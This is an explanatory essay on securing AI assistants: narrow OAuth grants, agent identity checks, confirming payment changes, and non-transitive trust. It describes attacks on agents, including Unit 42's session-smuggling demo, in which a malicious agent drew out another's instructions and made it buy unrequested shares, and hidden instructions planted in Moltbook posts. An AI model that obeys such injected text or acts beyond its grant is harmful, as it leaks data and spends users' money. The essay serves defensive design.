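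An investigator can search the log for everything the assistant did in Ana's name and cancel its tokens without signing her out. If one agent handed the job to another, the claim can also list the earlier actors, but under the standard, services should base access decisions only on the current actor.

The actor claim identifies the program that presented the token, but not the email that caused the program to act, and a hijacked assistant presents the same valid claim as an uncompromised one. Ben doesn't automatically see the claim either. The calendar service receives the token, while Ben receives an invitation from Ana's address that looks like her earlier ones unless the service labels it.

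South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, wanted outsiders to be able to check that they are dealing with an AI agent, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed. They proposed three linked tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies Ana, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent's ID token identifies the assistant, and can describe its abilities and limitations.
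- The delegation token, which Ana signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the assistant may do, until when, and how to revoke it.

Any service that trusts the identity provider could verify all three. Ana could also issue separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service could refuse an assistant that tried to use work documents to fill in a personal form.

South and colleagues discuss the proposal's drawbacks. Ana might have to sign in separately for each service, and the identity provider could track her assistant's activity across all of them. They did not report a test of the scheme, so there are no figures for how well it would work.

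Giving an assistant its own identity does not limit what it can access. Microsoft distinguishes delegated permissions, which a program uses on behalf of a signed-in user, from application permissions, which need no signed-in user and are approved in advance by an administrator. An assistant with application permissions acts under its own name, but an application permission for calendars covers everyone's calendar in the organisation unless the administrator restricts it. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) therefore pairs a managed identity for each agent with narrow roles.

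### Ways to narrow a grant

RFC 9396, published in 2023, lets a program send a structured description of the permission it needs instead of a scope. A program could ask to pay €120 to one named account, and the bank would ask Ana to approve that payment rather than transfers in general. This works only if the bank has defined such requests and enforces them. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also object in *Beyond OAuth* that each action would need its own approval, and that some values are unknown in advance. If Ana asks her assistant to pay a quarter of her bank balance towards a bill, the amount is unknown until the bank reports the balance.

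RFC 8707, from 2020, lets a program name the service it wants a token for. The calendar service then rejects a token issued for mail. This protects Ana if a dishonest or hacked service receives one of her tokens and tries to use it elsewhere. It doesn't protect her from a hijacked assistant that holds a valid token for each service.

Expiry limits how long a grant is open to misuse. *CreepScope* (2026) measures the authority that agents still hold after they have used it, and distinguishes limiting that authority from checking each action. A service can approve every action correctly and still leave an agent with permissions long after the task has ended. This is easy to overlook with OAuth, because an access token often lasts about an hour, but many vendors also get a refresh token, which lets them obtain new access tokens without asking again. Microsoft describes the relevant permission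 as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". To limit a grant to one hour, Ana has to withhold the refresh token or revoke the grant when the hour ends.

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small permanent set of permissions and lending it anything more. Each loan has an expiry date and a price, which the agent pays from a limited budget. Permissions to write cost more than permissions to read. The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two:

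multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the forbidden combination already present)

The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. The system refuses any request that would add the third. If an agent has read Ana's private files, their contents stay in its context after its permission to read expires, so that property keeps counting until the session ends and the software discards the context. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the scheme and leave open how well it would work.

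Macaroons, which a group of researchers mostly at Google introduced in 2014, are tokens that a holder can weaken but not strengthen. The service creates one with a secret key and a keyed hash, a function H that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

signature₀ = H(secret key, token identifier)

signature₁ = H(signature₀, "availability only")

signature₂ = H(signature₁, "expires at 3 pm")

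Ana's assistant can add another restriction without contacting the service, by hashing it with the latest signature. Removing a restriction requires the previous signature, which nobody can work out from the current one. When somebody presents the macaroon, the service repeats the calculation from its secret key and checks that every restriction holds. Ana's assistant could therefore give a helper a macaroon limited to one calendar and ten minutes, and the helper could not widen it. The restrictions would be pointless if the assistant also passed on its original macaroon.

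The same idea works without macaroons. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), software sets the maximum authority for a coding task before the agent reads any outside text, and any helpers the agent creates can only receive authority within that limit. Xu mentions a related system, ChainCaps, for which Jiang and colleagues proved that authority cannot grow as work passes from one tool to the next.

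None of this limits what the assistant writes, or to whom. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to cover both the choice of tool and the details of the action, including the recipient, amount and content. Google's permission to send email can't be restricted to particular recipients, so any limit has to be enforced by the connector or by a gateway, a program between the assistant and the mail service that checks each request. Many developers will have to add this check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent can use but don't, by default, authorise each call. An attacker could therefore trick an assistant into misusing a tool it is allowed to use, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

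A list of approved recipients stops the assistant from writing to strangers, which blocks one way of getting stolen data out. It protects Ben less, because he is on the list. To protect him, the gateway can also limit what messages contain, for example by allowing meeting invitations with fixed wording but no free text.

Letting the assistant write only drafts protects Ben too, but how firmly a product can enforce that limit depends on the email provider. Google's gmail.compose scope allows both drafting and sending, and Google lists no scope for drafts alone. A draft-only Gmail assistant therefore relies on its connector to block sending, because Gmail would allow it. Microsoft has separate permissions for drafting and sending. According to Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation for an Outlook connector, the connector requests Mail.ReadWrite, which lets it create drafts, but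 not Mail.Send. If an attacker took over the connector, Microsoft would still refuse to send messages through it, but the attacker could read, alter or delete what is in the mailbox.

### One meeting under two grants

Suppose Ana wants to meet Ben for 45 minutes in the next two weeks. The figures in this example are invented. Her mailbox holds 24,000 messages from 1,800 people and receives 50 more a day, and her calendar has 2,600 entries.

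Under the broad grant, she connects her whole mailbox and calendar and leaves them connected for 180 days. The assistant reads Ben's email, checks the calendar, writes a reply and sends an invitation.

Under the narrow grant, Ana types the request herself and gives Ben's address. The only calendar data the assistant can read is the times when she is busy. According to Sanooei's *Google Calendar API Free/Busy Query*, a free/busy query returns the start and end of each busy period, but no titles, guests or locations. The assistant picks a free slot and can then create one event, with fixed wording and Ben as the only guest. The grant expires after an hour.

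| | Broad grant | Narrow grant |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can read | 24,000 messages, 2,600 calendar entries | 34 busy periods |
| Whose text can reach it through the grant | 1,800 correspondents and any stranger who writes | Nobody's |
| Whom it can contact | Anyone | Ben |
| What it can send | Any number of messages, in any words | One invitation, in fixed words |
| How long the grant lasts | 180 days, or 4,320 hours | 1 hour |
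| Emails arriving in that time | 9,000, all readable | About 2, neither readable |

The narrow grant is open for 1/4,320 of the time, but that doesn't make it 4,320 times safer, because an attacker who plants text in advance can wait for the assistant to start work. The other rows matter more. The assistant never sees Ben's email, so instructions hidden in his messages have no effect. If an old note in its memory has already corrupted the assistant, the worst it can do to Ben through this grant is choose a bad time. It cannot send him a false invoice or pass hostile text to his assistant, because the gateway supplies the wording.

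Google's scopes alone cannot express this grant. The free/busy scope covers availability in general, and the program chooses the dates in each query, so the scope cannot enforce a two-week limit. Permission to create the event is even harder to limit. Google describes the scope for events on calendars the user owns as "See, create, change, and delete events", so an assistant with that scope could read all the titles and guests again. Ana would need a gateway that holds the broad token and passes on only the two kinds of request. She would have to trust the gateway, but it is an ordinary program with fixed rules that an email cannot change. Without a gateway, she can let the assistant suggest a time and send the invitation herself.

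She also gives up some help. The assistant doesn't know that her Tuesday lunch is easy to move, or that a meeting across town leaves her no time to get back. Some features may not work either. Cronofy's *Changes to Free/Busy Access* warns that its commercial scheduling service's built-in option for Microsoft Teams and Google Meet calls doesn't work with free/busy access. If Ben is away for both weeks, the task fails and the assistant has to ask for a longer window.

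### Permissions generated for each task

Ana won't set her assistant's permissions by hand every time she books a meeting. Several research teams have tried to generate them automatically from the user's request.

Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, does this at the services themselves. Each service uses a language model once to translate the user's task into a short program, and ordinary software uses that program to work out which calls to expect. Services sign the data they return, so if Ana asks to pay a quarter of her balance and the first bank reports $400, the second bank can verify that figure and will accept a payment of exactly $100. It would stop a payment of $101 and ask her about it.

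The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, workplace chat, office work, travel and shopping. It stopped all 634 calls that departed from the task, such as those that changed the recipient. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without asking the user anything and 29 triggered a request for approval, mostly because the wording left out a detail or referred to another document. After the researchers filled in the gaps, all 100 ran without a request for approval. The paper's summary gives only the result for the improved wording, but the 29% is probably closer to what users would experience, since few people write complete instructions. Translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, and every service involved has to pay it.

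*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a weakness remains, because a task can be ambiguous and a manipulated request may cover more than the user intended. Exact matching also works better for account numbers than for the wording of an email, which Ana wants the assistant to compose. And Ana can't switch PAuth on herself, because banks and mail providers have to adopt it first.

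In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a permission system that a single employer could install. A small language model reads the description of a task and predicts which of 15 permissions it needs, and the agent gets only those that its department also allows. Noyan measured exposure by adding up the permissions an agent received, counting the most dangerous ones three times. Compared with granting every permission, department limits alone reduced exposure by 27.9%, and department limits combined with per-task predictions reduced it by 84.4%.

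That figure includes permissions the system removed by mistake. On the 100 test tasks, the small model withheld at least one necessary permission from 21%, though with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%. A larger general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so for only 11%, but it gave 42% of the tasks at least one permission they didn't need, compared with 23% for the small model. Neither model, at any setting, met both of the criteria Noyan had set beforehand for a system fit for use: failing fewer than 10% of tasks and keeping precision at 0.90 or above.

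When Noyan used a fixed list of approved addresses, instead of the model, to decide about external email, the share of tasks that lost a needed permission fell from 21% to 18%. The tasks came from a made-up company. An attacker who can alter a task's description can still get the model to grant too much.

Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope works out the smallest set of existing OAuth scopes that covers an agent's plan, without relying on a model to choose them, and asks the user to approve any that are new. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. It added only 1% to 6% to the running time. But the permissions it grants can't be narrower than the provider's scopes, so an attacker who steers an assistant with permission to send email can still choose the recipient.

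South and colleagues would probably be wary of the model's role in PAuth and Noyan's system. They argue that plain language is too imprecise to enforce permissions by itself, and that machine-readable limits on particular files, accounts and tools should come first. They suggest that a model could draft those limits from the user's instructions, as long as the user checks the result. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that such limits still permit far more than a precise request calls for. The two approaches can work together, because a fixed limit on what the assistant can ever reach would contain the damage when the per-task prediction grants too much access.

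### Whether narrow grants just produce more prompts

Saltzer and Schroeder's principles also included psychological acceptability, meaning that protection has to be easy enough for people to use correctly. Critics can fairly claim that narrow grants fail this test. An assistant that repeatedly lacks the permissions it needs is either useless or constantly asking for more, and people who face constant requests stop reading them.

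*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found users of its coding agent accepted about 93% of permission prompts. This is limited evidence that users approve prompts carelessly, since most of those requests were presumably reasonable. A better test would measure how often people approve requests they should refuse.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran such a test on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved each action. Another had a model that approved some actions and passed on the rest. A third set a rule in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never"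 for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

The people who set rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed each action individually and 54% in the group with the model. The main reason was that they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action.

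Fewer prompts did not make people more careful, which counts against the simplest version of the fatigue argument. However, the study had no real money or messages at stake, and the unwanted actions came from the assistant itself instead of an attacker. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting participants later than the others. Still, just 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without prompting anyone.

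This suggests preferring limits that block an action outright over limits that ask the user to decide. Many outright blocks have no downside for the user. ChatGPT's Gmail connector did not need 18 of the 50 operations it could perform, so removing them would not have caused any failed tasks or extra prompts. A limit on permanent deletion would not bother most people who only want help with scheduling.

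Where a narrow grant does cause failures, the owner may still find the number of prompts tolerable. At Noyan's rate of 21%, someone who gave an assistant ten tasks a day would get about two requests a day for more permission. If the same request keeps recurring, Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the system ask the owner once whether to change the permanent set of permissions, so that the owner can consider it properly instead of in the middle of a task.

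The objection is strongest for open-ended jobs. If Ana asks her assistant to sort out her inbox, nobody can say beforehand which messages it will need, so a narrow permission to read would defeat the purpose. She can still let it read everything for only an hour and give it no way to send, share or delete messages. Ana can then send the drafts she likes.

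## Checking who another agent is and whom it acts for

Narrow permissions limit what Ana's assistant can do, but other people's assistants will still write to it. Suppose a message arrives from Ben's assistant, announcing that Ben has changed banks and asking Ana's company to pay his invoices into a new account. Four questions need separate answers before anyone acts on it:

1. Which software sent the message? It might come from a forger's program that has no connection with Ben.
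2. Which principal does that software act for? It might be a genuine assistant whose owner is only pretending to be Ben.
3. Did that principal authorise this request? Ben's own assistant might be following instructions planted in an email he never read.
4. Is the content safe to act on? Ben might have asked for the change but mistyped the account number, or the message might quote somebody else's hostile text.

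People can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to all four, especially if a product reduces the result to a single word such as "verified".

### Email authentication

If the request comes by email, Ana's mail provider has probably already checked part of the sender's address. Three standards deal with the domain, which is the part after the @ sign:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework). The domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks the list for the domain in the message's return address, which readers seldom see.
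- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sending service signs the message with a private key, and the receiving server checks the signature with a public key that the signing domain publishes.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance). The receiving server compares those results with the "From" address that the reader sees. The message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeded for a domain that matches the one in that address.

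Without the last step, a forger could pass SPF and DKIM with a domain of their own while showing Ana Ben's address.

SPF has been a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, since 2014. DKIM is an Internet Standard, the IETF's highest level. DMARC was an informational document until 20 May 2026, when the IETF moved it onto the Standards Track, as *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) announced. One change lets a domain's owner set a policy for subdomains that don't exist, which a forger might otherwise use. The core specification, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, still lets the receiving organisation decide what to do with a message that fails.

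A DMARC pass shows that the mail came through a service entitled to send for the domain. It doesn't show whether the sender was Ben, his assistant or a thief who has got into his mailbox, since all three use the same account. A forger who registers a domain that looks like Ben's can also pass, because the check is then made against the forger's domain. So the software handling Ana's mail has to compare the domain, letter by letter, with the one in her records. It should also take the DMARC result from her own mail server, because a sender can write a line in the email claiming that the message passed.

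### Agent cards and signed web requests

Agents can also contact each other directly. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google developed and the Linux Foundation now hosts, is an open standard for this. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use in several industries, including finance and insurance. An agent that accepts tasks publishes an agent card, a file that lists the agent's name, provider and abilities, the web address for sending it tasks, and the login methods it accepts.

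A forger can copy the card of Ben's agent and change only the web address, so that Ana's assistant sends its tasks to the forger. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes this attack, known as shadowing, and recommends signed cards to prevent it. The publisher puts the card's contents into a standard form, so that every program produces the same text from them, then signs that text with a private key. Ana's assistant puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the address, the check fails.

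But the card can also include a web address for fetching the public key. A forger can replace that address too and sign the altered card with their own key, and the signature will be valid. To catch this, Ana's assistant has to compare the key with one it saved earlier or got from a source it already trusts. Ghumare warns that a signature protects the card's integrity but does not establish identity, and that somebody still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The Linux Foundation says signed cards provide "cryptographic identity verification", which is true only after that decision. A2A has no standard registry where Ana could look up the right key.

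Agent cards have had a field for signatures since version 0.3 of the protocol. Version 1.0, which Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) dates to March 2026, specified how to create and check them, but signing is still optional. A card describes only the agent that receives tasks, so when Ben's assistant contacts Ana's, her side has to check whatever login credentials his assistant presents.

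Website owners have a similar problem when a bot fills in a form on their site. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, proposed that bots sign their web requests so sites can verify who sent them. Under the current version, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), the bot's operator publishes its public keys at a fixed web address, and each request can indicate where to find them. If a vendor signs for all its users with the same keys, the site learns which company's assistant is visiting but not that Ana sent it. The proposal is not yet a standard. An IETF working group's draft replaced Meunier and Major's in August 2026, and the group was still revising it in September.

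### Credentials that name the principal

A credential can show that Ben is behind a request only if it names him. An OAuth token with an actor claim can name both the principal and the agent, and the delegation token that South and colleagues proposed would also let outsiders check what the principal has allowed. Both kinds of token normally authorize a type of action, such as handling invoices, so a valid token doesn't show that Ben wanted this particular change.

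The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which works alongside A2A, uses signed records called mandates as evidence that the user consented to a purchase. More than 60 payment and financial organisations support it, according to the Linux Foundation. A new bank account for a supplier isn't a purchase, though, so Ben would need a different kind of signed authorisation for that.

A2A also lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorisation. Ghumare stresses that pausing does not grant authorisation, and that a credential obtained during one pause may not cover later messages in the same task. Ana's assistant should therefore refer such requests from other agents to her.

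This table shows how far each mechanism answers the first three questions. None of them can establish that the content is safe.

| Mechanism | Which software? | Which principal? | Was this request authorised? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Only the mail domain | Only the organisation behind the domain | No | SPF and DMARC are Proposed Standards, DKIM an Internet Standard |
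| Signed agent card | The agent, if the key is already known | Only the organisation that publishes the agent | No | In A2A 1.0, optional |
| Signed web request | The bot's operator | Not normally | No | IETF working-group draft |
| OAuth token with actor claim | Yes | Yes | Only the type of action | Published in 2020 as RFC 8693 |
| South and colleagues' delegation token | Yes | Yes | Only within stated limits | Research proposal from 2025 |
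| AP2 mandate | Not its main purpose | The buyer | Yes, for a purchase | Available, with support from over 60 organisations |

### Meta's support agent

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool for people who had been locked out. Users could ask it to email them a password reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system did not properly check whether the email address given matched the one on the account. An attacker could therefore claim somebody else's account, have the link sent to their own address and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code.

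The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by a breach that began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, treats the number as a minimum. But according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*, Meta calls it an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the logins. The attackers could reach private messages and linked accounts as well as the owners' own details, so other people were exposed too. Meta does not know what the attackers looked at.

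Whittaker describes hackers tricking a chatbot. Meta says in its letter that the AI tool worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code. Both descriptions fit the known facts, since the attackers made a false claim to the chatbot and the code behind it did not check it. If Meta is right, a model that was harder to persuade would not have solved the problem, because no model can find out who owns an email address by talking to the person who supplied it. The system needed an ordinary program to compare the two addresses before sending anything.

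The tool used a separate channel, email, but it let the person making the claim choose the address. A reset link is evidence of ownership only if it goes to an address the owner registered earlier.

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It then required the owners of affected accounts to prove their identity before logging in. According to Whittaker, there were reports in early June that the attacks were still going on, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's account. Meta promised to fix the address check before bringing the tool back and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

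### Moltbook

Meta's system failed to check a claim about a person, whereas Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, exposed the credentials that identified its agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by Wiz, the security company that reported the flaw, traces it to a database without proper access rules. Anyone who found a key in the site's public code could read and change the whole database, including 1.5 million access tokens. With an agent's token, a stranger could post and send private messages as that agent, and other agents had no way to tell the difference.

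Wiz reported the problem late on 31 January, and Moltbook's maintainers fixed it in four rounds over about three hours. The first fix stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive records, but they could still edit any post for another 75 minutes. Closing the database doesn't cancel tokens already copied, so after a leak like this the site also has to issue new ones.

Even a valid token gave little evidence of whether an agent or a person was posting. The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. A person could also post as an "agent" with a simple script. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites an estimate that humans may have influenced most active accounts.

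An access key is weak proof of who is using it, because an agent can post the key by accident. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a collection of 232,000 posts from 12 days, includes access keys and password-like strings that agents had posted publicly, so these leaked without any attack on the database. Wiz also found credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys, in some of the agents' private messages.

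Riegler and Gautam (2026) found 506 Moltbook posts with hidden instructions, 2.6% of the 19,802 posts they collected over 72 hours in the site's first days (*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*). A single account had published 60 posts, 59 of them duplicates, that asked readers to upvote a post and follow certain accounts, so the 506 posts do not represent 506 attackers or 506 different attacks. Riegler said in *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, published by the two researchers' institute, Simula, that people had instructed the most manipulative agents to behave that way.

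Riegler and Gautam conclude in their report's summary that manipulation between agents is "both effective and scalable". Their count of posts containing instructions supports this only weakly, because they didn't measure how many agents obeyed the instructions. The database was also open during at least part of their sampling period, so the name on a post doesn't prove who wrote it.

A test by the security company Zenity provides better evidence that agents acted on strangers' posts. Its researchers published posts on Moltbook with links to a website they controlled. Within a week, more than 1,000 distinct agent systems had visited the site, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents*. The link only recorded the visit. The researchers did not need to impersonate anyone, because the agents followed links from accounts they had no reason to trust.

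### Agent session smuggling

An agent can also be what it claims to be and still be hostile. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in October 2025 with an attack it named agent session smuggling. The team built two agents that communicated through A2A. The user's financial assistant consulted the other agent, a malicious research assistant, for market news.

A2A lets a conversation run over many messages, with each agent keeping track of what went before. The research assistant sent extra messages of its own between receiving the request for news and returning its answer. In one demonstration, it asked harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In the other, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. An ordinary chat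 window would have shown the user only the news summary at the end.

Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. The team controlled both agents and did not report how often the attack worked, so the demonstration shows that it can work, but not how likely it is to work against a well-defended product. Agents tend to trust the agents they are already working with, and the technique exploits this. Other systems with long conversations could have the same problem, though Unit 42 considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents.

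There is no flaw to patch, so Unit 42 recommends several defences. Software can compare each incoming message with the user's original request and end the conversation if it strays too far. The product can show users what their agent is doing while it works. Signed cards make impersonation much harder and help investigators identify the agent involved afterwards, but Unit 42 acknowledges that they don't stop an attacker from taking over a trusted agent. They also don't stop a verified agent from passing on somebody else's text.

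Unit 42 considers the most effective defence to be human approval through a separate channel that the model can't influence, such as a notification on the user's phone. If the model writes the approval prompt, an attacker who has manipulated the model can make the prompt misleading. A fixed form that shows the action, amount and recipient avoids this.

### Checking a change of payment details

If Ana approves a notification on her phone, it proves that she agreed to the change but not that Ben requested it. She needs confirmation from his side too. For the request that arrived from Ben's assistant, she could proceed as follows:

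1. Hold the request. Her assistant may log it and tell her about it, but it has no permission to edit suppliers' bank details.
2. Check the sender with ordinary software. For an email, this means the DMARC result and the exact domain. For an agent, it means comparing its key with the one saved from earlier dealings. If the key is new, a person should find out why before going on.
3. Match the request to a principal. Ana looks up Ben's company in records that existed before the message arrived, and checks that Ben is someone who may change its bank details. A salesman's assistant can be genuine and still have no authority over his employer's accounts.
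4. Look for authority for this particular change. A signed authorisation should name the supplier and the new account. General permission to handle Ben's invoices isn't enough.
5. Confirm with a human through a separate channel. Ana phones Ben, or his company's finance department, on a number from the signed contract. She asks the person to read out the new account number from a bank document.
6. Enter the confirmed number by hand, and send a notice of the change to the contact details already on file.

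Ana should make the call even if every earlier check succeeds. This table shows why, assuming that his company asks receivers to reject mail that fails DMARC and that Ana's assistant has saved his assistant's key.

| What really happened | Email check | Agent's key | Phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asked for the change | Passes | Matches | Ben confirms |
| A forger put Ben's address on an email | Fails | No match | Ben denies it |
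| A forger used a lookalike domain | Passes for the wrong domain | No match | Ben denies it |
| A thief is using Ben's mailbox | Passes | No match, unless the thief also controls the assistant | Ben denies it |
| A hostile email steered Ben's assistant | Passes | Matches | Ben denies it |
| Ben mistyped the number | Passes | Matches | Ben reads out a different number |

If an attacker has steered Ben's assistant, only the call catches the false request. The call must not rely on anything the attacker might control. If Ana uses a phone number from the message, she repeats the mistake in Meta's recovery tool. Her contact list is no safer if her assistant can edit it, because an attacker who steered her assistant earlier could have changed Ben's number. She can't confirm the request by text or chat if Ben's assistant answers those for him. Asking Ben to read out the account number works better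 than asking whether he has changed banks, because he may really have changed banks, and an attacker who knew that could have substituted their own account number in his message.

Confirming every message with a person would be far too much work. Ana's assistant can accept a meeting time from Ben's assistant after checking the sender, because a wrong time is easy to correct. Ana should confirm with a person when a request would change where money goes, give someone access to an account, disclose confidential information or do something else that is hard to undo. She should also confirm any change to the phone number or email address she uses for confirmation, since an attacker may ask for that change first and wait a month before mentioning a bank account.

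### The dispute over agent identity

Moltbook is a good argument for making agents identify themselves, because one person could register any number of them. Wiz suggested limiting registration or checking identity. If every agent's credential could be traced to a responsible person, victims would know whom to hold to account, and a site could block an abuser once instead of blocking each account separately. Riegler and Gautam suggest considering human verification for some high-impact actions by agents.

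The privacy objection is that an identifier good enough for accountability can also be used for tracking. Suppose Ana's assistant shows the same credential to a pharmacy, a recruiter and a support group. If the three compare records, they can work out that the same person contacted them all. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, lists this among the limitations of agent cards. It also lists the fact that a card exposes all of an agent's abilities to anyone who looks it up, which would help an attacker choose a target.

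*SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposes selective disclosure as a remedy. The issuer signs a credential that contains several facts, each concealed separately, and the agent reveals only those that the recipient needs. Ana's assistant could then prove that it may arrange her meetings without revealing that it can also reach her bank account. Selective disclosure alone doesn't prevent tracking, because the issuer's signature is the same each time the assistant shows the credential. To prevent it, the assistant would need a new credential for each recipient, and the issuer could still know whose they were. The proposal is an early individual draft, and a newer one had replaced it by September 2026.

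Identity checks could also give a few large companies effective control over which assistants can use the web. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google, which has its own AI assistant. Under their scheme, operators publish their own keys and don't need permission from either company, but a website can still refuse a bot with a valid signature. Large companies would gain control if most sites came to rely on a few of them for lists of approved bots. People running OpenClaw at home would be hurt most, because few sites would recognise their keys. The same could happen with A2A, which has no standard registry, if large companies end up running the directories that everyone else depends on.

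This is still a prediction, and both projects have some protection against it. The IETF develops its standards in public, and the Linux Foundation's role means that no single vendor controls A2A. But a credential can follow an open format and still be refused, so smaller operators have reason to watch how sites use these standards as well as how they are written.

The amount of identification could also depend on the request. To arrange a meeting, Ben's assistant only needs to know it is dealing with the same assistant as last time, and a key that Ana's assistant uses only with Ben would be enough. A change of bank details requires a named person whom Ana can phone. Ben gives up very little privacy by providing this, since his name and his company's bank details are already on the invoices he sends her.

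## Deciding how far trust carries along a chain

Those checks cover Ben and his assistant. But much of what the assistant sends will be information from other sources, such as a restaurant tip from Ben's friend Priya or a paragraph from a web page. Ana trusts Ben and Ben trusts Priya, but that is not enough to show that Ana can act on what Priya wrote.

Trust usually isn't transitive, which means it doesn't carry along a chain the way "taller than" does. In *Trust and Reputation Systems* (2007), Jøsang gives the example of Alice, who trusts Bob to look after her child, while Bob trusts Eric to fix his car. That gives Alice no reason to leave the child with Eric.

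A chain of trust can fail even when everyone has the same purpose in mind. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, imagines that Bob gets excellent service from a mechanic, Carol, and honestly recommends her to Alice. But Carol is attracted to Bob and has been giving him special treatment, so Alice gets a worse deal. Bob was right to trust Carol, but his experience was evidence only of how she treats him.

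Christianson also objects that automatic transitivity would take the decision away from Alice. If Bob chose to trust a thief, Alice would be trusting the thief too, perhaps without knowing it. *Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997) had already argued that nobody should have to accept a system in which B can add to A's trust assumptions without A's consent. Many systems work that way anyway, and *Transitive Trust*, a Columbia University lecture slide, notes that A often doesn't know about the arrangement.

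### Four things Ana might trust Ben for

"Ana trusts Ben" can mean at least four things:

- Identity. Ana is confident that a message came from Ben's account.
- Competence. Ben is good at the task itself, such as judging a restaurant where he has eaten. Jøsang calls this functional trust.
- Recommendations. Ben is good at choosing other people who are competent. Jøsang calls this referral trust.
- Delegated authority. Somebody has given Ben permission to act for them, for example to accept a date on his company's behalf.

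According to Jøsang, trust can pass along a chain only if the last link is functional trust, every earlier link is referral trust, and all of them cover the same purpose. Ana can use Priya's opinion of a restaurant if she trusts Ben to know whose taste is good (referral trust) and Ben trusts Priya's taste (functional trust). Her confidence can be no stronger than the final link, so if Ben is only fairly sure about Priya, his recommendation can't make Ana certain.

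Systems can be designed to pass delegated authority along a chain. Jøsang describes systems in which the owner of a resource accepts a series of linked certificates as proof that a third party may use it. This works because the owner has agreed to the rules, whatever they think of anyone's judgement. But authority to act doesn't guarantee that the information passed along is correct. Ben's assistant may be authorised to accept an invitation for him and still pass on the wrong address.

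The encryption program PGP was designed with these distinctions in mind. Its users need to know that a public key belongs to the person named on it, so they sign the keys of people they have checked. Finney (1996), in *Transitive trust and MLM*, describes a case in which Alice signs Bob's key, Bob signs Clara's and Clara signs Don's. Alice trusts Bob as a signer, and Bob trusts Clara. But Alice doesn't know Clara, so she can't rely on Clara's signature on Don's key. Phil Zimmermann, who designed this "web of trust", insisted that "trust is not transitive". To rely on everyone Bob trusts, Alice would have to know how carefully he signs keys and how well he judges other people's care.

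In the manual for GnuPG, a program that uses the same model, *Validating other keys on your public keyring* distinguishes a key's validity from trust in its owner. A key is valid if it belongs to the person named, while trust means confidence in that person as a signer of other keys. By default, GnuPG accepts a key that the user has signed, or one that carries signatures from one fully trusted or three marginally trusted signers, if the path back to the user's own key is no more than five steps long. The user still has to rate each signer personally, so trust does not pass automatically along the chain. The Linux Foundation notes that later versions of PGP added explicit delegation because large organisations found it hard to manage every rating by hand.

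Finney thought the web of trust worked well enough in small groups but poorly for the general public, because people are very unlikely to know someone who has signed a stranger's key. An assistant that accepts only people its principal has already rated will have the same problem with newcomers.

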